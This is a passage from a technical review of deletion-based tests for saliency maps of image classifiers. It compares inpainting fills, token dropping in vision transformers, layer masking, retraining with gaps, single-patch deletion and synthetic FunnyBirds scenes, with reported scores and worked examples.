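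Inpainting also made LIME's maps slightly less repeatable. When Lindl and colleagues ran each version ten times per image, agreement on the ranking of the top ten segments was 0.89 for plain LIME, 0.85 with LaMa and 0.72 with DeepFill, where 1 is perfect agreement. They suggest this is because the content painted into one segment depends on which others are hidden. Agarwal and Nguyen had found that DeepFill made LIME more consistent, but they compared it with grey fills, which change the image much more than plain LIME's fill, the segment's own average colour.

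Diffusion models can also restore too much. Picard and colleagues show a photograph with two masks, one random and one more structured. A diffusion model generated nearly the same scene from both, so the two maps would get similar deletion scores, which would reveal little about which map was better.

*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes inpainted images as staying in-distribution, meaning similar to the images the classifier learned from. That may often be true, but the rose hips show that an ordinary picture can still contain the evidence the test was supposed to delete.

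*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes to compare how people and AI models describe them. To check that the results did not depend on one inpainter, the researchers regenerated all 1,306 edited scenes with a different type of inpainter. The main difference between people and models remained. A deletion test could use the same check, but two inpainters may fill a gap in the same way, for example by continuing snow with more snow.

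### The husky in the snow

Picard and colleagues use a well-known example to argue against inpainting in deletion tests. A classifier recognises a husky only by the snow behind it. A faithful saliency map ranks the snow first, so the test deletes the snow, and the inpainter replaces it with more snow. The class score hardly changes, so the faithful map scores poorly. If the test deletes the dog, the inpainter paints snow there too, which adds evidence for the class.

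Whether this is the inpainter's fault depends on the average score over plausible contents. Suppose a photograph has four equal parts, three of snow and one of a husky, and the class score is 0.9 if there is snow anywhere and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose also that if any snow is visible, the rest of the background is certainly snow, and that snow appears in half of husky photographs and a tenth of all photographs. The average score is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 when only the husky is left, and 0.18 when nothing is left.

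| Order and fill | None deleted | 1 part | 2 parts | 3 parts | All | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow first, average over contents | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Dog first, average over contents | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Snow first, inpainter always paints snow behind a husky | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The flat start of the first curve is correct, because two thirds of the snow is redundant when the last third is enough to infer it. The average measures how much the deleted pixels add to what the remaining pixels already reveal, not which pixels the classifier uses. It still ranks the faithful map first, because the score drops when the last of the snow is deleted.

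In the third row, the faithful map loses its lead because the inpainter fills in a likely background as if it were certain. Picard and colleagues conclude that a fill should not depend on the image at all, though they leave open that better inpainters could become reliable enough. Their conclusion goes further than the example requires, but a test that uses one inpainted picture per step is closer to the third row than to the first. Leftover snow between the dog's legs would make the problem worse, as the rose hips did.

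### Painting in the runner-up class

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, chose what to add to the image instead of trying to add nothing.

1. Find the classifier's second most likely class for the photograph.
2. Divide the saliency map into 16×16 patches and hide the top 10 to 50%.
3. Ask Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text, to fill the hole, using the name of the second class as the prompt.
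4. Count a success only if that class becomes the top prediction.
5. Weight each success by how far a new saliency map for the second class falls on the repainted patches, or on areas that already supported that class.

A change from "flatworm" to "crossword puzzle" would no longer count, unless "crossword puzzle" was the runner-up. The table shows how far the scores of real saliency methods were, on average, from the score of a random map, with each test's results rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

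| Test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Runner-up inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The new test separated real maps from random ones best on all three convolutional networks, though blur did slightly better on the transformer. SmoothGrad, an averaged gradient method, ranked first on the convolutional networks under the older tests, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, ranked first under the new one. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the unnatural images in the older tests had raised the scores of SmoothGrad's scattered maps.

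That fits the earlier evidence on borders, but the new test may have the opposite bias and favor compact maps. Stable Diffusion handles distant single pixels badly and needs a connected area to paint a convincing object. Compact maps provide such an area, which random maps usually lack. The patches may also account for some of the change, because Wang and Wang found that Grad-CAM scored better than gradient-based maps under every fill once they deleted large patches.

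In one study, 22 participants strongly preferred the maps that the new test ranked first. This is evidence that the maps look plausible, not that they are faithful. The test also measures whether repainting a region can turn one class into another, which is different from whether the classifier needed that region. The test stops at 50% because above that, Stable Diffusion often succeeded simply by adding another object.

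### Information removed and distance from real images

Picard and colleagues measured how much each fill removed by how far the network's raw class scores fell as the fill spread. They measured how unfamiliar the filled images were by the same nearest-neighbour distance as in their insertion tests. Fills that removed more also moved the images further from the training data, and no existing fill did well on both measures.

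The two scales are not fully independent. Raw scores can fall because the evidence is gone or because the network is failing on a strange image, and both look like removal. The trade-off is still a useful warning, since a fill that does well on only one scale may be doing the wrong thing. Leaving the photograph unchanged, for example, keeps it perfectly familiar but removes no evidence.

Testing the fill by itself avoids some of this ambiguity. If a picture contains nothing but fill, a classifier with 1,000 classes should give each one a probability near 0.001. Most of the fills that Picard and colleagues tried fail this test. With a fill that fails, an insertion curve starts, and a deletion curve ends, with evidence for some class that has nothing to do with the photograph.

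They therefore computed a fill for each network. A network's last layer turns a list of features h into raw class scores,

scores = Wh + c,

where W is a grid of weights and c a list of fixed offsets. If h is zero, only c remains, and no feature supports any class. The method takes the average strength of every wave in the dataset's photographs and keeps it fixed. It then shifts the waves' positions to make ‖h‖², the sum of the squared features, as small as possible. Fixing the strengths gives the picture the same balance of coarse and fine detail as a photograph.

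This fill offered a better trade-off than the existing ones. Its removal score is unsurprising, because driving the features to zero lowers the raw scores almost by definition. On the other scale, the distance from a zero feature list to the nearest training image is the length of the shortest feature list in the training set. That distance is limited but need not be small.

The zero also applies only to a picture made entirely of fill. A half-deleted photograph combines fill and original, and its features need not be a mixture of the features of the two. A border also remains between them. If the fill has as much contrast as a typical photograph but is unrelated to the original, the average squared step across the border is about 2σ², so the typical step in the red channel is about 83 levels, compared with 58 for a mean-colour fill.

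Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that the search may not find the best possible fill. The fills for nine networks looked very different from one another, so each network needs its own. The researchers' comparison shows that the fill has better properties but doesn't show whether it ranks saliency methods correctly.

Blücher and colleagues viewed fills that depend on the image more favourably. They scored each fill by the average probability of the original class after they deleted regions at random. Diffusion inpainting scored highest on both of their ResNet-50 networks. Patches from other training images scored low even though they came from real photographs, probably because they did not match their surroundings.

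A high score could also mean that the diffusion model had restored the object. But Blücher and colleagues found that diffusion fills produced scores and internal activations close to those of a vision transformer that skips the deleted patches. This is better evidence than realism alone that diffusion can approximate true removal, at least for random holes, though a deletion test makes its holes where the map is highest.

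### Combining the two deletion orders

The fill may matter less if the score can cancel its effect. Blücher and colleagues try to do this with the symmetric relevance gain, the difference between the scores when the most relevant pixels are deleted first and when they are deleted last. If a random map scores R, a perfect map can beat it by at most R in the first order and 1 − R in the second, so the combined maximum is 1 for any fill.

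They ran each of their 40 set-ups, which combined five fills, four numbers of regions and two ResNet-50 networks, on 100 ImageNet photographs. They got 17 different rankings of the saliency methods when they deleted the most relevant regions first, and 23 when they deleted the least relevant first. The combined score produced 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

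The scores themselves also varied less. For layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time, the combined score had a variance of 0.0005 across the 40 set-ups, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the separate orders measured relative to random deletion.

Using the same fill for the explanation and the test still gave some advantage. Blücher and colleagues used a simple inpainting algorithm as the fill when they tested Shapley values, which average a region's contribution over many combinations of the other regions. The values scored 0.47 when they were computed with the same algorithm and 0.40 when they were computed with the mean colour. Even with the mean colour, they beat layer-wise relevance propagation, which scored 0.35.

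Picard and colleagues attribute their own less stable rankings to the earlier fills removing too little information. This is only partly convincing, because the patches from other training images had lowered the class probability steeply. The number of methods probably matters too. Blücher and colleagues compared seven entries, if random deletion counts as one, and these can be ranked in 5,040 orders. Picard and colleagues' twelve methods can be ranked in about 479 million, so closely matched methods have many more chances to change places. Schinagl and colleagues still report insertion minus deletion as a measure of faithfulness in 2026, alongside the separate scores.

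## Classifiers that can leave a region out

A deletion test needs a fill only if the classifier needs a value at every position. A vision transformer doesn't, because its attention layers accept any number of tokens. A program can therefore delete part of an image by leaving out the tokens that represent it.

### How a transformer can skip part of an image

A typical vision transformer processes a 224×224-pixel image as follows:

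1. It cuts the image into a 14×14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. A patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.
2. It multiplies these numbers by a learned table of weights to produce a token.
3. It adds a position code to each token, which is a learned list of numbers for that place in the grid. Attention ignores order, so without these codes the network couldn't tell the top of the picture from the bottom.
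4. It adds one more token, which gathers information for the prediction.
5. It passes all 197 tokens through the attention layers.

To delete half the image, a program discards 98 of the 196 patch tokens after step 3. The others keep their position codes. Attention then updates each remaining token i with a weighted average,

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

Here vⱼ is the information that token j supplies, and sᵢⱼ measures how relevant it is to token i. After the deletion, both sums have fewer terms. Suppose a token draws on four others with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Deleting the last two raises the first two weights to 0.57 and 0.43. A black patch would still have a token and take a share of the weight.

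Each token starts from the pixels of a single patch, so no step of the calculation combines a kept pixel with a fill. Blacking out a checkerboard of 98 patches creates 5,824 boundary pairs, but dropping their tokens creates none.

### Predictions with half the tokens gone

Jain and colleagues compared a small transformer, ViT-S, with a ResNet-50 of similar size (22 million parameters against 26 million). Both networks were trained with the same basic image alterations, so these cannot explain the difference between them.

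After losing a random half of its tokens, the transformer still spread its predictions almost evenly over the 1,000 classes instead of concentrating them on a few, as ResNet-50 did. In all three deletion orders, the transformer usually kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the image. When its prediction changed, the new class was usually related in meaning to the old one. A smaller transformer showed the same advantage over a ResNet-18.

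A stable prediction does not prove that the deletion worked, since a classifier that ignored its input would also be stable. Jain and colleagues' test of LIME maps is better evidence. It distinguished the transformer's own map from a random one, but could not do so for ResNet-50, so the transformer was sensitive to which patches it lost. Dropping tokens uses no fill, so the transformer's LIME maps also did not depend on a fill colour.

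Part of the improvement comes from the transformer itself. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches in the same ViT-S instead of dropping them, it showed more missingness bias than with dropped tokens, but still much less than ResNet-50. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite earlier work in which transformers kept up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the image blacked out. One likely reason is that the borders of the black patches line up with the borders between tokens, so no token contains an edge between photograph and fill.

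Researchers still use fills on transformers. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) sets a transformer's 196 patches to zero one by one and measures the gap between the two deletion orders. On ImageNet, its method leads the runner-up by 0.382 to 0.369, but it does slightly worse when the most relevant patches are deleted first. Because the lead is so small, the test would be worth repeating with dropped tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, blurs regions of the picture and reprocesses the whole picture at every step.

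*Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) drops tokens until the prediction changes. In one example, the probability that an image showed a polyp fell to 0.44.

### What dropping tokens cannot do

A program can only drop whole tokens. Jain and colleagues dropped a token if any pixel in its patch belonged to the region they wanted to delete. For a 56×56 block, this removes at least 16 patches, or 4,096 pixels instead of 3,136. If a scattered map selects every fourth pixel in every fourth row, every patch contains 16 selected pixels, so this rule would delete the entire image. Dropping tokens therefore cannot test whether a fine-grained map marks the right pixels within a patch.

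In some models, the holes have to be even larger. *SpurLens* (2025) drops tokens in Qwen2-VL, a model that processes images and text. Qwen2-VL cuts images into 14×14-pixel patches but later merges them in groups of four, so the smallest possible hole is 28×28 pixels.

A token is also either present or absent, so Jain and colleagues could not use dropping tokens with Fong and Vedaldi's method, which adjusts a mask gradually and needs values between 0 and 1.

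Other designs make it difficult or impossible to remove a region just by dropping its tokens. If patches are 16 pixels wide but start every 8 pixels, each one shares all its pixels with its neighbours, so removing those pixels completely means dropping nine tokens. If convolutional layers process the image first, a token may contain traces of pixels well outside its own patch. A convolution applied to the grid of tokens would bring back the original problem, because it needs a value in every cell.

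A standard transformer has usually trained only on complete sets of tokens, so an image with 98 of them is unfamiliar. To test how much this mattered, Jain and colleagues trained another ViT-S with half the tokens missing. The two models behaved similarly when tokens were dropped, which suggests that the smaller number had little effect on the original model.

Sridhar and colleagues had less success using attention masks on medical images. These masks give missing tokens zero weight, which has the same effect as dropping them. Their linear correction of the class scores often left a smaller class shift than the masks did. On tables of medical data, a decision-tree model's built-in handling of missing values sometimes made the shift larger.

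However, their measure counts any change in class frequencies as bias. If a program removes most of a brain scan, some tumours disappear with it, and a good classifier should predict "healthy" more often. The linear correction has an advantage on this measure because it learned to reproduce the predictions for complete scans.

Position codes can also leak the shape of the removed region, because the codes of the remaining tokens show where the hole is. Balasubramanian and Feizi write that dropping tokens would make a transformer "completely insensitive" to the colour and shape of the mask, but this is true only of the colour. If someone removed a pair of sunglasses this way, the surrounding tokens would trace a rough outline of them. A network trained on complete images has had no opportunity to connect such outlines with classes, but ROAR-style retraining, with tokens dropped according to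 a saliency map, would provide one.

### Layer masking for convolutional networks

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking to give convolutional networks a similar ability without retraining. The network receives the mask along with the image, and both pass through every layer:

1. Set the deleted cells to zero.
2. Fill the cells just inside the hole with the average of their known neighbours, and work inwards until the filled strip is as wide as the layer's filter.
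3. Apply the layer.
4. Mark an output cell as present if its filter covered at least one kept cell, and as missing otherwise.
5. Repeat for the next layer. At the end, average the features over the present cells only.

Deleting the middle two values of the row 100, 102, 104, 106, 108, 110 and applying step 2 in one dimension gives 100, 102, 102, 108, 108, 110. The largest difference between neighboring values is 6, compared with 108 when the deleted values are filled with 0.

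The output cannot depend on the deleted pixels, because every filled value comes from kept ones. But small holes shrink quickly. After ResNet-50's first pooling layer, a single 16×16 hole should be four cells wide, but the rule in step 4 leaves it only one cell wide. The network treats the rest of the hole as present and fills it with smooth content from the surroundings. For small holes, layer masking is therefore closer to inpainting than to dropping tokens.

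When layer masking deleted 16×16 patches in random order, the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve was 0.577, more than twice the area with a black or grey fill. Accuracy stayed above 70% with half the patches gone. Deleting the most salient patches first lowered the area to 0.484, so it did more damage than random deletion, as expected. With black patches, it had done less damage than random deletion.

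The researchers then changed only how they treated the border. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, averaged over region shapes and deletion orders.

| Treatment of deleted regions | Accuracy area |
|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.388 |
| Grey fill | 0.440 |
| Layer masking, zeros at the border | 0.450 |
| Layer masking, averaged border | 0.560 |

Without the averaged border, layer masking was hardly better than a grey fill. The versions with and without that border hide the same pixels and pass the same mask through the network, so the comparison is some of the most direct evidence that abrupt borders cause much of the damage.

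Layer masking also improved LIME's maps. On 512 images, greying out the 20 highest-ranked patches reduced accuracy to 33% when the maps were made with layer masking, 61% with grey and 70% with black. The test itself used grey, so a matching fill cannot explain why layer masking did better.

To test whether the shape of a hole reveals the class, Balasubramanian and Feizi deleted objects along their outlines. They then cut each mask into quarters and moved the pieces to opposite corners. Layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the intact masks and the highest with the broken ones. They interpret this large gap as a sign that the network relied less on the mask's shape. But the broken masks also leave parts of the object visible, and layer masking helps the network use whatever is visible, which would widen the gap anyway. The low accuracy with intact masks is stronger evidence, because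 layer masking otherwise tends to keep this network's accuracy high.

### Training with random gaps

A classifier can also learn to cope with gaps if its training images contain them. ResNet-50 did so when Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of the patches in each training image. These gaps do not depend on the image's class or on any saliency map, so the network cannot learn to infer the class from them. The same trained network can be used to test every saliency method, whereas ROAR requires a new network for each method and level of deletion. But the network trained with gaps is still different from the original, and training with half of each image missing may teach it to rely on more parts of the object.

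Balasubramanian and Feizi's results show how much training can change the area under the accuracy curve. The table gives this area for two ResNet-50 networks when image patches are deleted in random order.

| Training | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Modern, including grey regions | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.605 |

The second network also performed well on images with black patches, although the patches in its training images were grey. It had probably learned something general about artificial patches, but other parts of the modern training recipe may have helped.

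### Deleting one patch at a time

A deletion test removes anywhere from none to all of an image, so even a network trained with half of each image missing is tested on unfamiliar images. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) matched training and testing exactly in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* by deleting only one patch at a time in both. They call the resulting measure the in-domain single-deletion score.

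1. Divide each image into 16 patches of 56×56 pixels.
2. Continue training the classifier for 30 rounds, with one random patch set to zero in half of the images.
3. For each test image, set each patch to zero in turn and record how far the raw class score falls.
4. Add up the saliency values in each patch.
5. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between these totals and the drops, then average it over all images.

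Every saliency map is tested with the same 16 holes, so no map can gain an advantage by creating more edges than another. The edges may still exaggerate the importance of some patches. A hole in the middle of the image has 224 boundary pairs and one in a corner has 112, which could slightly favour maps that highlight the centre.

The extra training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on complete images only slightly, from 76.1 to 76.9%. With the most damaging patch deleted from each image, accuracy rose from 41.9 to 54.0%. The ranking of saliency methods hardly depended on the fill. Rankings based on noise and blur had correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the ranking based on zeros, whereas Picard and colleagues found unstable rankings for ordinary deletion.

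The next table shows ResNet-50 results for three tests. Higher values are better in every column, but the first column is on a different scale from the others.

| Saliency method | Ordinary deletion | One patch, original network | One patch, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.395 | 0.168 | 0.075 |
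| Integrated Gradients, noise reference | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |

Most of the reordering among these five methods happens between the first two columns, before any retraining, and retraining only swaps the top two. Unfamiliar images therefore matter, but so does the number of patches deleted. Hesse and colleagues point out that ordinary deletion still ranks pixels by a map of the complete image even after most of that image is gone. When they made a new map after every deletion, Integrated Gradients did best.

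An occlusion map that used the same patches, fill and retrained network would get a perfect 1, because it would record exactly the drops that the test measures. For any other method, the score in effect measures only how well the method predicts that map. The test also undervalues regions that repeat information found elsewhere in the image, such as one of several goldfish.

This may help explain why a network called BagNet scored 0.797, far above every result in the table. BagNet adds up evidence from small pieces of the image, so its patches contribute almost independently, as the test assumes. The test is also coarse, and most methods scored between 0 and 0.06 when it used 64 patches instead of 16.

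The same test can be run on a transformer without a fill. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* drops one token at a time, which leaves 195 of 196 and makes the input only slightly unfamiliar. For each image, the paper divides the largest drop in class probability from removing a token outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop from removing one inside it.

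On 26,317 ImageNet photographs that three transformers all classified correctly, this ratio averaged 0.64 for a network trained on labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. DINO and MAE have the same architecture as the first network but first learned from unlabelled images. In some photographs, the most influential tokens covered a watermark.

### Leaving a part out before drawing the picture

A program that generates artificial scenes can remove part of an object before it draws the image. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) has 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. If the program leaves out the beak, the picture shows whatever was behind it, with no fill and no artificial border.

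They also included birds with missing parts in the 50,000 training images. If several species matched the remaining parts, the training label divided the probability equally among them. Two species that differ only in their tails would each get 0.5 for a bird without a tail. Here, counting the matching species gives the average over plausible contents that defines true removal.

A single missing part rarely leaves the species in doubt. The available parts allow 2,592 birds, and only 21 others differ from a given bird in just one part. The test therefore measures the drop in the raw class score when a part is removed, because the score can fall even if the prediction stays the same. It then compares this drop with the total saliency in that part.

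Hesse and colleagues rescale the rank correlation so that 0.5 means no relationship. In their 2024 comparison of tests, Integrated Gradients scored 0.587 on the birds, RISE 0.576 and Grad-CAM 0.555, which correspond to correlations of only 0.17, 0.15 and 0.11. Grad-CAM no longer had the large lead it held on ordinary deletion. A version of Integrated Gradients also came first in the retrained single-patch test. These results don't prove that added edges had inflated Grad-CAM's deletion score, though. The bird parts are small, and the 2023 paper suggests that coarse maps may do badly because they locate small parts poorly.

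The birds are much simpler than photographs. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but the classifiers learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed. They recommend using the birds alongside tests on natural images. Later work has used the birds for other purposes. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), for example, uses the outlines of the parts to check whether the image patches behind an explanation all show the same part.

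*SceneForge* (2026) draws more realistic scenes of furnished rooms, with and without a particular object. It was designed to supply training data, but its image pairs could show how much a classifier relies on a chair or a lamp. Removing a lamp may also remove its shadow and reflections, so a saliency test would have to count changes outside the lamp's outline too.
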